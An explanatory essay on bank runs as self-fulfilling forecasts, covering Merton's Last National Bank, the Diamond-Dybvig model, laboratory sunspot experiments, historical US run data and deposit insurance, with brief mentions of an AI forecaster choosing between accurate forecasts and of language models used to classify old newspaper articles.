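# Deposit insurance and self-fulfilling forecasts: removing the bank-run equilibrium instead of managing what is predicted

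## Banks, runs and forecasts that make themselves true

A bank run happens when many depositors rush to withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will not be able to pay them later. A run can make a bank fail even if it could repay all its debts given enough time, because no ordinary bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors on the same day. A forecast that a bank will fail can therefore come true because enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money.

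A society can try to prevent bank runs by controlling what people hear about banks, or by changing the banking system so that bad news no longer gives depositors a reason to run. Federal deposit insurance, in force in the United States since 1934, attempts the second. The same choice arises with AI systems whose predictions reach people who can act on them.

### A small bank

Banks take deposits from many savers who want their money back at short notice, and lend it to fewer borrowers who want to keep it for years. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 primer from the Bank of England, call this maturity transformation and treat it as inherent in the business. The bank lives on the gap between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays savers. An invented bank, with figures in millions of dollars, might look like this:

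| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits, payable on demand | 92 |
| Loans, due over several years | 90 | Capital | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Capital is the owners' money, which they paid in for shares or left in as past profit. Farag and colleagues point out that it is a source of funds and not an asset, although people often speak of banks "holding" it. This bank has already used its 8 million. Capital absorbs losses, so the owners, not the depositors, bear the first 8 million of losses on bad loans.

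Banks promise to pay on demand, even though they have lent the money out, mostly because savers do not know when they will want it. Dybvig (2022), who shared a Nobel prize for the bank-run model he built with Douglas Diamond in 1983, mentions a health expense, a sudden need to get away, and a classic car for sale down the street in his prize lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*. Depositors cannot prove these private needs to the bank, so it has to pay whoever asks, not only those with a real need. On a normal day, few people ask. Chicago Booth Review (2015), in an account of Diamond's research, compares the arrangement to insurance, since the bank pools many uncertain needs and expects few of them to arise together.

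The loans are much harder to turn into cash. Dybvig's example is a loan to a developer with a half-completed shopping centre. The developer has already spent the money on concrete and cannot repay it, and the unfinished building would sell for very little. If the bank tried to sell its loans to another bank, it would also get a low price. The buyer knows less about the borrowers and suspects that the bank is selling its worst loans, so it bids low on all of them. Economists call this the "lemons" problem, after George Akerlof's work on markets where sellers know more than buyers.

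### Illiquid and insolvent

Suppose borrowers default on 12 million of the small bank's loans and the bank recovers nothing. Its assets are now worth 88 million and it owes depositors 92 million. The bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. It remains insolvent even if no depositor hears about the defaults and the bank pays out cash as usual for months.

Now suppose every loan is good, but depositors ask for 30 million on Monday morning. The bank has 10 million in cash, and its borrowers will repay their loans on schedule but not early. This bank is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay now, although its assets, held to maturity, would cover all its debts with 8 million to spare.

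An illiquid bank can become insolvent by selling loans in a hurry to pay depositors. If buyers offer 70 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell about 28.6 million of loans to raise the missing 20 million. It loses 8.6 million on the sale, which is more than its capital, and is left with 61.4 million in loans against 62 million in deposits, even though no borrower has missed a payment. At that price, withdrawals above roughly 28.7 million make the bank insolvent.

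Farag and colleagues note that, just as forced sales reduce a bank's capital, doubts about its capital can cause creditors to withdraw. Once a run has begun, an outsider may find it very hard to tell whether bad loans caused it or the losses resulted from it. Judging whether a rumour ruined a bank therefore requires knowing what the bank's fundamentals (the quality of its assets, its capital and its sources of funding) were before the panic.

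### What depositors expect of one another

An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour in which each person does what is best given what the others do. Dybvig gives the example of two people, in the days before mobile phones, who have agreed to meet in New York but not where. If each expects the other to be at Grand Central, both go there and neither regrets it. The same is true of the Empire State Building. There are therefore two equilibria, and which one occurs depends only on what the two people expect.

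The small bank's depositors are in much the same position. If they all withdraw at once, the bank can raise at most 73 million, 10 in cash and 63 from selling every loan at 70 cents, against the 92 million it owes. The last depositors in the queue get nothing. So a depositor does best to withdraw if they expect the others to, and otherwise to leave the money in unless they need it. There are two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one, the run equilibrium, in which everyone withdraws and depositors as a group lose 19 million. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in a 2009 speech quoted by Chicago Booth Review that a panic may be irrational for the group but entirely rational for each person in it.

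The same bank, with the same loans and capital, may survive the year or fail depending on what its depositors come to expect. A model of banks with several equilibria therefore seems realistic, although Dybvig recalls that economists used to consider such models defective because nobody could predict from them.

### Merton's Last National Bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, described a fictional run on a sound bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing under its president, Cartwright Millingville. One Wednesday he notices two dozen men from the steel plant and the mattress factory queuing at the tellers' windows, which is odd because the factories do not pay until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent, and the depositors who believe it have come for their money. Longer lines of more anxious people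 follow on Thursday, and the bank fails.

Merton insists that the bank was solvent and would have lasted for many years without the rumour. His definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires this, because the prophecy must be false when first made and then provoke behaviour that makes it come true. For most purposes, a self-fulfilling forecast can be defined more loosely as a prediction that comes true because people act on it. This definition leaves open whether the bank might have failed anyway, which is often disputed for real banks.

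Merton observes that predictions can make themselves true only in human affairs; predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He also notes that whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right. A record of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the bank. Merton calls the opposite case, where the reaction to a forecast prevents the event, the suicidal prophecy. For example, a warning of heavy traffic can prevent congestion by sending drivers onto other roads.

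### Fixed points

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that a public forecast can be right even if announcing it changes the outcome. If P is the announced forecast and R(P) is what happens once people have heard it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. Such a value of P is called a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one if R is continuous and the quantities are bounded. For a single probability, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

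Finding the fixed point is another matter. The forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent. There may also be more than one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, which readers then use in deciding whether to withdraw. They suppose that a forecast of p leads to an actual probability of

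p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Putting some numbers through that formula gives:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance once readers have acted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% point is unstable. A newspaper that started slightly above it and kept revising its forecast to match the result would move up to 90%, and one that started slightly below would move down to 10%. But any of the three forecasts would be accurate if printed, so even an honest and skilled forecaster would still have to choose between them, and the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

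### Two remedies

One remedy is to control the forecast and what else depositors hear, without changing their incentives. For example, the newspaper could print 10% instead of 90%, the government could punish rumours, or the bank's president could reassure the queue. The other remedy is to change the institution, which changes the shape of the curve. Oesterheld and colleagues note a condition under which only one fixed point can exist. For a single probability, the condition holds if a one-point change in the forecast never moves the actual chance by more than some fixed fraction of a point. In the extreme case, depositors with nothing to lose would ignore the forecast, and the curve would be a flat line at whatever level the bank's fundamentals warrant. That level could still be high, because a bank full of bad loans can fail whatever the newspaper predicts.

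Merton firmly favored changing institutions. His main subject was racial prejudice, and he doubted that education campaigns would cure it, because people do not give up false ideas simply on being shown the truth. He returned to banks for evidence that institutional change could work. He counted an average of 635 bank suspensions a year in the 1920s, 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, and 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. Depositors no longer had reason to panic, he wrote, "because deliberate institutional change has removed the grounds for panic". He saw the same pattern in trade unions. White unionists had excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, and once unions admitted them, the strikebreaking that had seemed to justify the exclusion virtually disappeared.

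This is an early and clear statement of the case for changing the institution, but Merton's bank figures only partly support it. They count suspensions of every kind, including those of banks that had made bad loans as well as those of banks ruined by rumour, and they cannot be used to separate the effect of deposit insurance from that of other laws of the period. Merton himself allowed that legislation had perhaps not abolished money panics. His reasoning is stronger than his statistics. Millingville's depositors had a good reason to run once they expected others to. Telling them that the rumour was false would not have removed that reason, since each still had to worry about what the rest believed. Deposit insurance does remove it, because depositors who are sure of being paid have no need to run even if they believe the rumour.

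Deposit insurance is a guarantee by a third party to pay the depositors of a failed bank up to a cap. In the United States, the third party is a federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC's *Deposit Insurance at a Glance* (2024) gives the standard cap as $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, per ownership category. The cap was unchanged when *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) reported on a plan by community banks to offer coverage above it.

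Reassurance costs little, but it leaves the run equilibrium in place, so another rumour can start the same rush. A capped guarantee leaves deposits above the cap exposed. It also creates moral hazard, meaning that someone takes more risk because others bear part of the loss. According to Chicago Booth Review, a bank may gamble more freely when it knows that a risky investment will not set off a run.

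## How an expected run becomes an actual run

A bank can suffer a run even if all its loans are good and it can sell any of them for what it lent. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of how this happens. They gave the bank in their model completely safe assets because, as Dybvig explained in his prize lecture, everybody already knew that banks with risky assets can fail. They wanted to see whether depositors' expectations alone could bring down a bank.

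### Three dates and two kinds of depositor

The model has three dates, 0, 1 and 2. At date 0, everyone has one unit of wealth and can put it into a long investment that grows to R units by date 2, with R greater than 1. Anyone who stops the investment at date 1 gets back only the original unit. Stopping early therefore loses the growth but none of the original money, which is much better for the bank than a forced sale at 70 cents on the dollar.

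At date 0, people know only the odds of being impatient or patient. At date 1, each person learns which they are, but nobody else can tell. Impatient people need to spend at date 1 and have no use for money afterwards. Patient people want to spend at date 2, though they can withdraw their money at date 1 and keep it at home until then.

In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) gives an example with R = 2 and 100 people, 25 of whom will turn out to be impatient. Without a bank, an impatient person ends up with 1 and a patient person with 2, for an average of 1.75. Cautious people would accept less than 2 if they turn out to be patient in exchange for more than 1 if they turn out to be impatient. No insurance company could sell them that cover, because anyone could claim to be impatient. A bank can provide it by promising more than 1 to anyone who withdraws at date 1, without asking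 why.

The size of this early payment, r1, depends on how much people dislike risk. Diamond measures the satisfaction from spending an amount c as 1 − 1/c, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With that measure, the best contract pays patient depositors √R times as much as impatient ones. Whatever the bank pays out early also stops growing, and the two conditions together give

r1 = √R / (1 − t + t√R),

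where t is the share of impatient people. With R = 2 and t = 1/4, r1 is 1.28 and patient depositors get 1.813. The average payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.68, but average satisfaction rises from 0.375 to 0.391. At date 0, then, everyone prefers the bank to investing alone, provided that only the impatient withdraw early.

### What waiting pays

The bank pays 1.28 to each depositor who asks at date 1, in order of arrival, until it has nothing left. It has no outside owners, so the depositors who wait share whatever remains at date 2.

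Suppose a share f of depositors withdraws at date 1. To pay them, the bank has to stop r1·f of its investments. The remaining 1 − r1·f grows by a factor of R, and the 1 − f depositors who waited divide it equally. Each of them gets

V2 = R(1 − r1·f) / (1 − f),

or nothing if the withdrawals have used up all the assets. If only the 25 impatient depositors withdraw, the bank pays out 32 units and keeps 68. Those 68 double to 136, and the 75 patient depositors get 1.813 each. None of them would rather have had 1.28, so this is an equilibrium, and a good one.

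Putting other values of f into the formula gives:

| Share withdrawing at date 1 | Payoff to waiting | Payoff to withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| 40% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.28 for about 78% of depositors, nothing for the others |

Waiting pays less as f rises because every early withdrawer takes out 1.28 after putting in only 1, at a time when the investments have not yet grown. The depositors who stay bear the difference. Setting V2 equal to r1 gives the tipping point,

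f = (R − r1) / (r1(R − 1)) = 0.72 / 1.28 = 56.25%.

The impatient quarter of depositors will withdraw whatever happens, so the bank reaches this point when about 42% of the patient depositors also withdraw. After that, every patient depositor does better by withdrawing too.

If all 100 depositors try to withdraw 1.28 each, the bank can pay only about 78 of them, since its assets are worth 100. A patient depositor who foresees this does best to join the queue, because queuing gives roughly a 78% chance of getting 1.28, while a depositor who waits will certainly get nothing. Everyone withdrawing is therefore also an equilibrium.

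The run equilibrium is much worse than the good one. In the good equilibrium, depositors receive a total of 168 units, 32 at date 1 and 136 at date 2. In a run they receive 100. The other 68 units are growth lost because the bank had to stop its investments. Diamond and Dybvig regarded such lost production as the main harm from real bank runs, in which banks call in loans and borrowers have to abandon productive work. They also pointed out that a run leaves depositors worse off than if the bank had never existed, because people who invested alone would have received at least 1 unit each, and 2 if they turned out to be patient.

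The bank could rule out runs by promising only r1 = 1. Waiting would then always pay 2, however many others withdrew. But depositors could get the same payoffs without a bank, so the bank would provide no insurance. Diamond and Dybvig showed that a run is an equilibrium for any promise above 1.

### From forecast to outcome

Depositors in the model all choose at the same time, without seeing what the others do, so each has to act on a forecast of f. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast and everyone believes it.

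With any forecast below the tipping point of 56.25%, the patient depositors stay and 25% of depositors withdraw, while with any forecast above it, everyone withdraws. Diamond gives two examples of inaccurate forecasts: a forecast of 27% leads to withdrawals of 25%, and a forecast of 99% leads to withdrawals of 100%.

The step has two stable fixed points, at 25% and 100%. A newspaper that printed a forecast near either one and then corrected it to match the outcome would reach that point in one correction. At exactly 56.25%, patient depositors do equally well by staying or leaving, and the forecast would come true if exactly the right share of them happened to leave. This fixed point is unstable, like the 60% forecast in the earlier newspaper example, and Diamond and Dybvig set it aside.

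The newspaper can again be exactly right with either of two forecasts, 25% or 100%, but depositors lose 68 units if it prints 100%. Among mistaken forecasts, accuracy is a poor guide to the harm done. A newspaper that prints 50% is wrong by 25 percentage points but does the bank no harm. One that prints 57% causes a run even bigger than it predicted, and is wrong by 43 points. If its editors try to learn from the error, they will print 100% next time.

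It matters a great deal that everyone reads the forecast. For the good equilibrium to give way to a run, the share of depositors expected to withdraw early has to jump from 25% to more than 56%. Diamond argues that this takes something nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story about the bank's poor performance would be enough, even if many readers knew it was false.

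Diamond suggests that a bank should have a large lobby or fast tellers, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has started. Borrowing from people who do not all follow the same news also protects a bank somewhat. Stopping a run is harder than avoiding one, because the bank has to convince every depositor that the run will end and that the other depositors believe this too.

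### Sunspots

Diamond and Dybvig's model has two stable equilibria but no rule for which one occurs. They suggested in passing that the outcome might depend on a random event that everyone observes. Their examples were a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, and "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". The event need not reveal anything about the bank's fundamentals. If depositors take it as a sign that others will withdraw, they have reason to withdraw too, and their withdrawals produce the run they expected.

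Economists use "sunspot" for any public event that has no direct bearing on what people will earn but may still coordinate what they do. David Cass and Karl Shell worked out the theory in a 1983 article. Dybvig stresses that sunspots are only the extreme case, chosen to show that even an irrelevant event can be enough to start a run. Events that do affect the bank, a little or a lot, can also coordinate depositors. Most of the examples on Diamond and Dybvig's list are of this kind. A bad earnings report gives depositors some information about the bank's assets and a reason to worry that others will withdraw. A gloomy government forecast may do both as well, which makes it hard to say afterwards how much of a run came from the information.

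Random selection also explains why people would deposit money in a bank that might suffer a run. A run leaves depositors worse off than having no bank, so nobody who expected one would deposit. But Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will deposit at least some of their wealth if the chance of a run is small enough, because the benefits of the good equilibrium in ordinary years can then outweigh the danger.

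How small the chance of a run must be for people to deposit depends on how much they fear ending up with nothing. On Diamond's measure of satisfaction, spending nothing is infinitely bad, so nobody would deposit everything if a run were at all possible. If people can split their wealth between the bank and the long investment, and the bank still promises 1.28, a calculation with Diamond's other numbers shows that they deposit something only when the chance of a run is below about 16%. At a 1% chance, they deposit about 63% of their wealth. The possibility of a run can therefore shrink a bank even in years when no run happens.

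Suppose the triggering event occurs in one year out of a hundred. An honest forecaster would give the bank a 1% chance of a run at the start of the year and raise that to 100% if the event occurred. But if depositors treat the forecast itself as the trigger, the forecaster has no independent event to predict, and the chance of a run depends on what the forecaster decides to publish.

Diamond and Dybvig show that an irrelevant forecast could cause a run, but not how often one would. Later economists tried to fill this gap with models in which weak fundamentals trigger the run. Dybvig finds it unsatisfying that nobody has explained how depositors come to know which equilibrium the others have in mind. He adds that studies of actual runs describe more complicated behaviour than the model does, though he does not think this undermines the model's main lessons.

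### Random forecasts in the laboratory

Economists can rarely test the sunspot idea on real banks, because almost any news about a bank might contain information about its condition. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, avoided this problem by running a bank in a laboratory and generating the news at random.

Arifovic and Jiang recruited 18 groups of ten people at Chapman University in California. In each round, every participant had one experimental dollar in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. Withdrawers received the promised r1, and the bank then doubled what was left and divided it among those who had waited. No depositors were impatient, so everybody was free to wait. If too many people withdrew for the bank to keep its promise, it split its money equally among them. Arifovic and Jiang note that the two equilibria do not depend on payment in order of arrival,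 since an r1 above 1 is enough to produce them.

Before each choice, everyone saw the same forecast. It predicted that either at least or at most a certain number of people would withdraw, and that number was always the tipping point. The forecast was random, with an 80% chance of repeating the previous one. Participants read in the instructions that the forecasts were random and more likely to repeat than to change, and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many people would withdraw. Each group played 50 rounds for money after six practice rounds, in which Arifovic and Jiang fixed the number of withdrawals in advance so that the forecasts came true. This made the forecasts seem more reliable than they were, but earlier experimenters had found such training necessary.

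Six groups played with each of three values of r1. A higher early payment makes waiting riskier, because fewer withdrawals are enough to spoil it. The averages were as follows:

| Early payment r1 | Withdrawals at the tipping point | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1.54 | 3 of 10 | 3.30 | 8.39 |
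| 1.82 | 1 of 10 | 8.09 | 8.78 |

Hardly anyone withdrew at 1.11 and nearly everyone did at 1.82, whatever the forecast. The forecasts had a large effect only at 1.54, where the bank ran out of money in 82% of the rounds with a high forecast and 19% of those with a low one. The runs reduced participants' earnings, which would have been 2 each if all had waited and 1 each if all had withdrawn.

Four of the six groups at 1.54 followed the forecasts to the end, switching back and forth between the two equilibria. The other two began the same way, but in their early rounds with a low forecast, too many people kept withdrawing for the forecast to come true. After a few such failures, low forecasts no longer reassured people. After 20 rounds in one group and 26 in the other, people stopped responding to the forecasts and withdrew almost every time, and neither group recovered.

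Arifovic and Jiang conclude that people look to a public signal when they are unsure what others will do. When the early payment was very low or very high, participants could guess the others' choices from the payoffs alone. When it was 1.54, waiting offered more money but withdrawing was safer, and it was not obvious which most people would prefer.

### Larger groups

For *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to play the same game in groups of ten or of 78 to 90. An early payment of 1.54 put the tipping point at 30% of depositors, and one of 1.33 put it at 50%. Some groups saw forecasts that tended to repeat, as in the earlier experiment, and others saw forecasts that were equally likely to be high or low each time. The researchers counted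 a group as settled if at least 80% of its members played the same strategy in the last ten rounds.

| Early payment and type of forecast | Six groups of 10 | Four groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54, forecasts that tended to repeat | 4 waited, 2 ran | 4 ran |
| 1.54, high or low equally likely | 3 ran, 2 followed the forecasts, 1 waited | 4 ran |
| 1.33, forecasts that tended to repeat | 6 waited | 4 waited |

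No large group settled on following the forecasts. One followed them for a while, but when a low forecast returned in the 39th period, too few people went back to waiting and the group ended in a run. The small groups' results also weaken the earlier finding. In the Chapman sessions, four of six groups followed the forecasts to the end. The first row of the table has the same payoffs, group size and forecast persistence as those sessions, but none of its six groups did so. Arifovic and colleagues call this kind of coordination fragile, even in small groups.

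The researchers had not expected size to matter, because every standard theory they consulted counts ten players as a large group. They offer two possible explanations, which their experiment could not separate. First, people may find a crowd harder to predict than a small group and so choose the safe option. In a questionnaire afterwards, between 16% and 22% of people in the large groups at 1.54 described a strategy of withdrawing first because it was safer and perhaps waiting later, while hardly anyone in the small groups did. Second, one person among ten can change the share of withdrawals by ten percentage points, which may be enough to bring the group back across the tipping point. One person among 80 changes it by little more than one point, so waiting to encourage others has a cost and almost no effect.

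*Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes* (Belotti, Campioni and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a game where each bank's members changed over time. About 40% of participants withdrew at first in banks of every size, but the medium and large banks then moved towards a run. On average, the probability of withdrawing was 12% higher in large banks than in small ones.

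Despite these results, random forecasts do seem to have influenced large groups in the first paid round of the 2020 experiment. Participants had not yet seen how their group behaved, and the payoffs were the same for all groups at 1.54, but some saw a high forecast and others a low one. In the large groups, 64% of people withdrew after the high forecast and 31% after the low one. In the small groups, the figures were 68% and 23%. Arifovic and colleagues caution that someone who acts as forecast may not be acting because of the forecast, but a gap this wide is hard to explain otherwise. The forecasts lost influence later, once people could see what their group had done in earlier rounds.

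For real banks, the first round is probably the better comparison, because depositors do not get 50 attempts at the same run and a failed bank does not reopen with its money restored. But the practice rounds had taught participants to expect accurate forecasts, and the stakes were small, with average earnings of 22 euros for a two-hour session. Real forecasts also usually contain some information, which should make people more inclined to follow them. Arifovic and Jiang expect their result to hold in that case, but they did not test it.

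The experiments also suggest how much the terms of a deposit matter. In Diamond's example, a run needs about 42% of the patient depositors to withdraw, between the 30% at which every large group ran and the 50% at which every group waited. If the bank promised 1.20 instead of 1.28, a run would need about 56%. Depositors would keep more than nine-tenths of the gain in satisfaction that the bank gives them, because a small departure from the best promise reduces that gain very little. A run would be harder to start, but a forecast that everyone would withdraw could still come true.

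## How often false alarms brought down sound banks

Models and laboratory experiments cannot show how often expectations alone ruined sound banks. The United States before 1934 offers the most evidence, because it had thousands of small banks, frequent panics and no federal deposit insurance. But official records listed the banks that closed, not the ones that survived a run, so economists could not say how dangerous a run was. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) filled much of this gap with a list of nearly 4,000 runs compiled from old newspapers.

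### Which banks a run can ruin

Correia and colleagues start with a bank that has cash C, loans L and deposits D. Each dollar of loans will pay θ dollars if the bank holds it to maturity, so θ measures the bank's fundamentals. The bank is insolvent if C + θL is less than D, which means that

θ < (D − C) / L.

If depositors ask for more than the bank's cash, the bank closes and a receiver takes over the loans, which lose a fraction ρ of their value. A run can therefore ruin any bank with

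θ < (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L).

Suppose D is 90, C is 10, L is 100 and ρ is 0.2. The bank is insolvent below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 1.00 it is solvent, but a run can ruin it. At 0.90, for example, the bank has assets of 100 against deposits of 90. If everyone runs, the bank pays out its 10 in cash and closes owing 80, but the receiver gets only 72 for the loans.

A solvent bank may be able to avoid this by suspending payments to depositors for a time while keeping its loans. Examiners inspect its books, and it reopens if they find it solvent. If the suspension costs 5% of the value of the loans, the bank survives whenever θ is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. The table compares four banks, each of which still owes 80 after paying out its cash.

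| θ | Loans held to maturity | Loans after an examination | Loans in a receiver's hands | Effect of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75 | 71.3 | 60 | The bank was already insolvent |
| 0.82 | 82 | 77.9 | 65.6 | Ruins a solvent bank |
| 0.90 | 90 | 85.5 | 72 | Ruins a solvent bank unless it can suspend |
| 1.05 | 105 | 99.8 | 84 | Depositors get all their money in any case |

Suspension shrinks the vulnerable range from 0.80–1.00 to about 0.80–0.84. It works this well only if the examiners judge the bank correctly and depositors believe them.

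### Three theories of runs

In Diamond and Dybvig's theory, depositors' expectations alone determine whether a vulnerable bank suffers a run, so a bank at 0.99 is in as much danger as one at 0.81.

Goldstein and Pauzner's (2005) *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* tied runs to the bank's fundamentals. In their model, each depositor has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the bank's condition. Someone whose estimate is just above 0.80 cannot be sure the bank is solvent and knows that people with lower estimates will withdraw, so they withdraw too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate expects those withdrawals and also withdraws. The same reasoning works downwards from 1.00, where staying is safe. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same threshold, with a run at every bank below it and at none above.

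Correia and colleagues calculate this threshold for their own bank, assuming that the private estimates are almost exact:

θ* = (D − C) / ((1 − ρ)L) × (1 − c / ln(D/C)).

Here c is the convenience value of leaving a dollar in the bank. If c is 5 cents, the threshold in the example is about 0.98. A bank at 0.97 would fail, even though it has assets of 107 and deposits of only 90. Weak fundamentals trigger the run in this model, but a bank can be weak enough for a run while still clearly solvent.

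The single threshold also depends on the estimates being private. If all depositors see the same imprecise public signal, both a run and no run are again equilibria in a middle range. A published forecast is a public signal, so one in a widely read newspaper could bring back the uncertainty that Goldstein and Pauzner removed.

Other economists, including Gary Gorton, attribute runs to confusion after bad public news. Depositors hear that the stock market has fallen, that local firms are failing or that another bank is in trouble, and they cannot tell which banks the news affects. They may then run on a sound bank.

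The theories differ most clearly on what should happen after a run. In the standard versions of the first two, depositors know the bank's condition almost exactly and run only if a run would ruin it, so every run ends in failure. If depositors are confused, they will sometimes run on strong banks, and many of those banks should survive.

### Finding the runs

Correia and colleagues started with 372 million newspaper articles, most of them from the Library of Congress. They searched for combinations of words such as "bank" and "run", then used a cheap language model to remove obvious mistakes. *Using AI to Let History Speak About Bank Runs* (2026), their post on the New York Fed's blog, explains why keywords were not enough. A keyword search can pick up an article about a ship that runs into a riverbank and miss one about depositors "clamoring for their money" because it never uses the word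 "run".

A better model read the remaining 801,000 articles and recorded each bank, date and event. The researchers then matched the banks to historical lists and grouped reports about the same bank into episodes. Finally, three language models from different companies read up to 25 articles on each episode and voted on what had happened.

The database contains 3,984 runs from 1863 to 1934. Banks survived 2,074 of them and failed in the other 1,910. The newspapers also reported 8,431 failures with no sign of a run, more than four-fifths of all failures in the database.

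To check the database, Correia and colleagues compared it with events in published histories and a trade journal, and with 271 runs that eight undergraduates had found by hand over a month. For national banks, which held federal charters, the database contained about 95% of the known events. Most of the gaps arose because articles were missing, not because the models misread them. These checks are good evidence that the models missed little of what newspapers reported. They are weaker evidence about runs that no newspaper covered, since most of the comparison lists also came from newspapers.

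### Weak banks and strong banks

National banks had to publish their balance sheets, so the researchers could measure how strong each one was before a run. They did this by predicting its risk of failure from its capital, funding and other accounts, using only data from earlier years. The main results below concern the 1,280 runs on national banks.

About 1.1% of the weakest tenth of banks suffered a run in a given year, compared with less than 0.25% of the strongest tenth. A run raised the chance of failure that year by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth and by about 10 points for the strongest. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that about one in 150 of the weakest banks suffered a run and failed in a given year, compared with fewer than one in 4,000 of the strongest.

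For all national banks, the increase was 38 points. Most of the failures came within about a month of the run.

The 10 points for strong banks probably overstate the danger to sound ones. A balance sheet does not show undiscovered fraud or losses the bank has not admitted, so some banks that looked strong were not.

Bad news helps explain the runs that balance sheets do not. Given one bank that was about to survive a run and one that was not about to have a run, someone using only their balance sheets could tell which was which 62% of the time. Adding news about the economy and local banks raises this to 76%. For runs that ended in failure, the figure is 84% with balance sheets alone, and the news adds only about four points.

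The kind of news mattered too. A run was much more likely if another bank in the same city had suffered one the year before. But when two banks in a city had runs in the same year, each run was 14 percentage points less likely than other runs to end in failure, as one would expect if frightened depositors were running on sound banks as well as bad ones. About 30% of these runs still ended in failure, so depositors had reason to be afraid. But a run was more likely to bring down the bank when many local businesses were failing, which meant real losses for the banks that had lent to them.

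Over half of all runs did not end in failure, which is hard to reconcile with the standard forms of the first two theories. Confusion explains these runs better. The runs that did end in failure fit Goldstein and Pauzner's account of weak banks, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that depositors ran on banks that were already insolvent. The difference matters because in Goldstein and Pauzner's model many of the failed banks could have been saved.

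Correia and colleagues favour the simpler explanation for most failures. Banks that failed after a run had been losing deposits and accumulating bad loans for years, much like banks that failed without one. In *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, they add that examiners who inspected failed banks mostly found poor assets. When they presented the new study at a conference in July 2026, they used the sums that receivers recovered to estimate that runs on solvent banks account for at most 7% to 20% of failures. The higher figure assumes that closing a bank destroys 20% of its value, as in the example above. It is an upper limit, not a best estimate, but it would still mean that runs brought down many sound banks.

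### How banks survived

Newspapers often reported what a bank did during a run. Correia and colleagues used a language model to look for common responses and counted how often each appeared.

| Reported response | Runs the bank survived | Runs that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paid depositors who asked | 67% | 24% |
| Made a public show of strength | 46% | 14% |
| Had its books examined | 33% | 70% |
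| Received money from owners or investors | 26% | 29% |
| Stopped all payments | 25% | 91% |
| Borrowed from another bank | 18% | 13% |
| Involved the local clearing house | 13% | 9% |
| Limited withdrawals | 11% | 7% |

The table cannot show which responses worked. Paying everyone may help a bank survive, or the bank may be able to pay because it is already sound. Suspension appears to cause failure here only because every bank that fails also stops paying.

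In May 1884, the president of the Second National Bank of New York turned out to have lost $3 million of the bank's money by speculating. His wealthy father covered the loss, but depositors ran on the bank anyway. The bank kept paying them and posted a federal examiner's certificate of solvency in both front windows. The run was over by the next day.

The Metropolitan National Bank, also in New York, suspended payments the day that run began. The city's clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, sent a committee to inspect the bank's assets and lent against them. The bank reopened the next day. Across the whole period, runs on national banks in cities with a clearing house were about 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure. Those cities may have differed in other ways, but the Metropolitan's case shows how a clearing house could help.

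Trust companies in New York took deposits much as banks did, but in 1907 they did not have the clearing house's protection. When speculators' losses set off runs that October, the clearing house examined and supported its members but refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company, which was not a member. The Knickerbocker suspended payments and reopened the following March with new capital.

Some banks that reopened after a run closed within months. The Metropolitan lost nearly 90% of its deposits over the summer of 1884 and closed for good that November, although an examiner had called it sound and able to pay every dollar it owed. Because it liquidated voluntarily rather than through a receiver, the study counts it as having survived the run. Two other New York banks got through runs in October 1907 with the clearing house's support but closed in January 1908 after further withdrawals.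 Their depositors eventually got all their money back. The count of failures after a run therefore leaves out some of the sound banks that runs helped to close.

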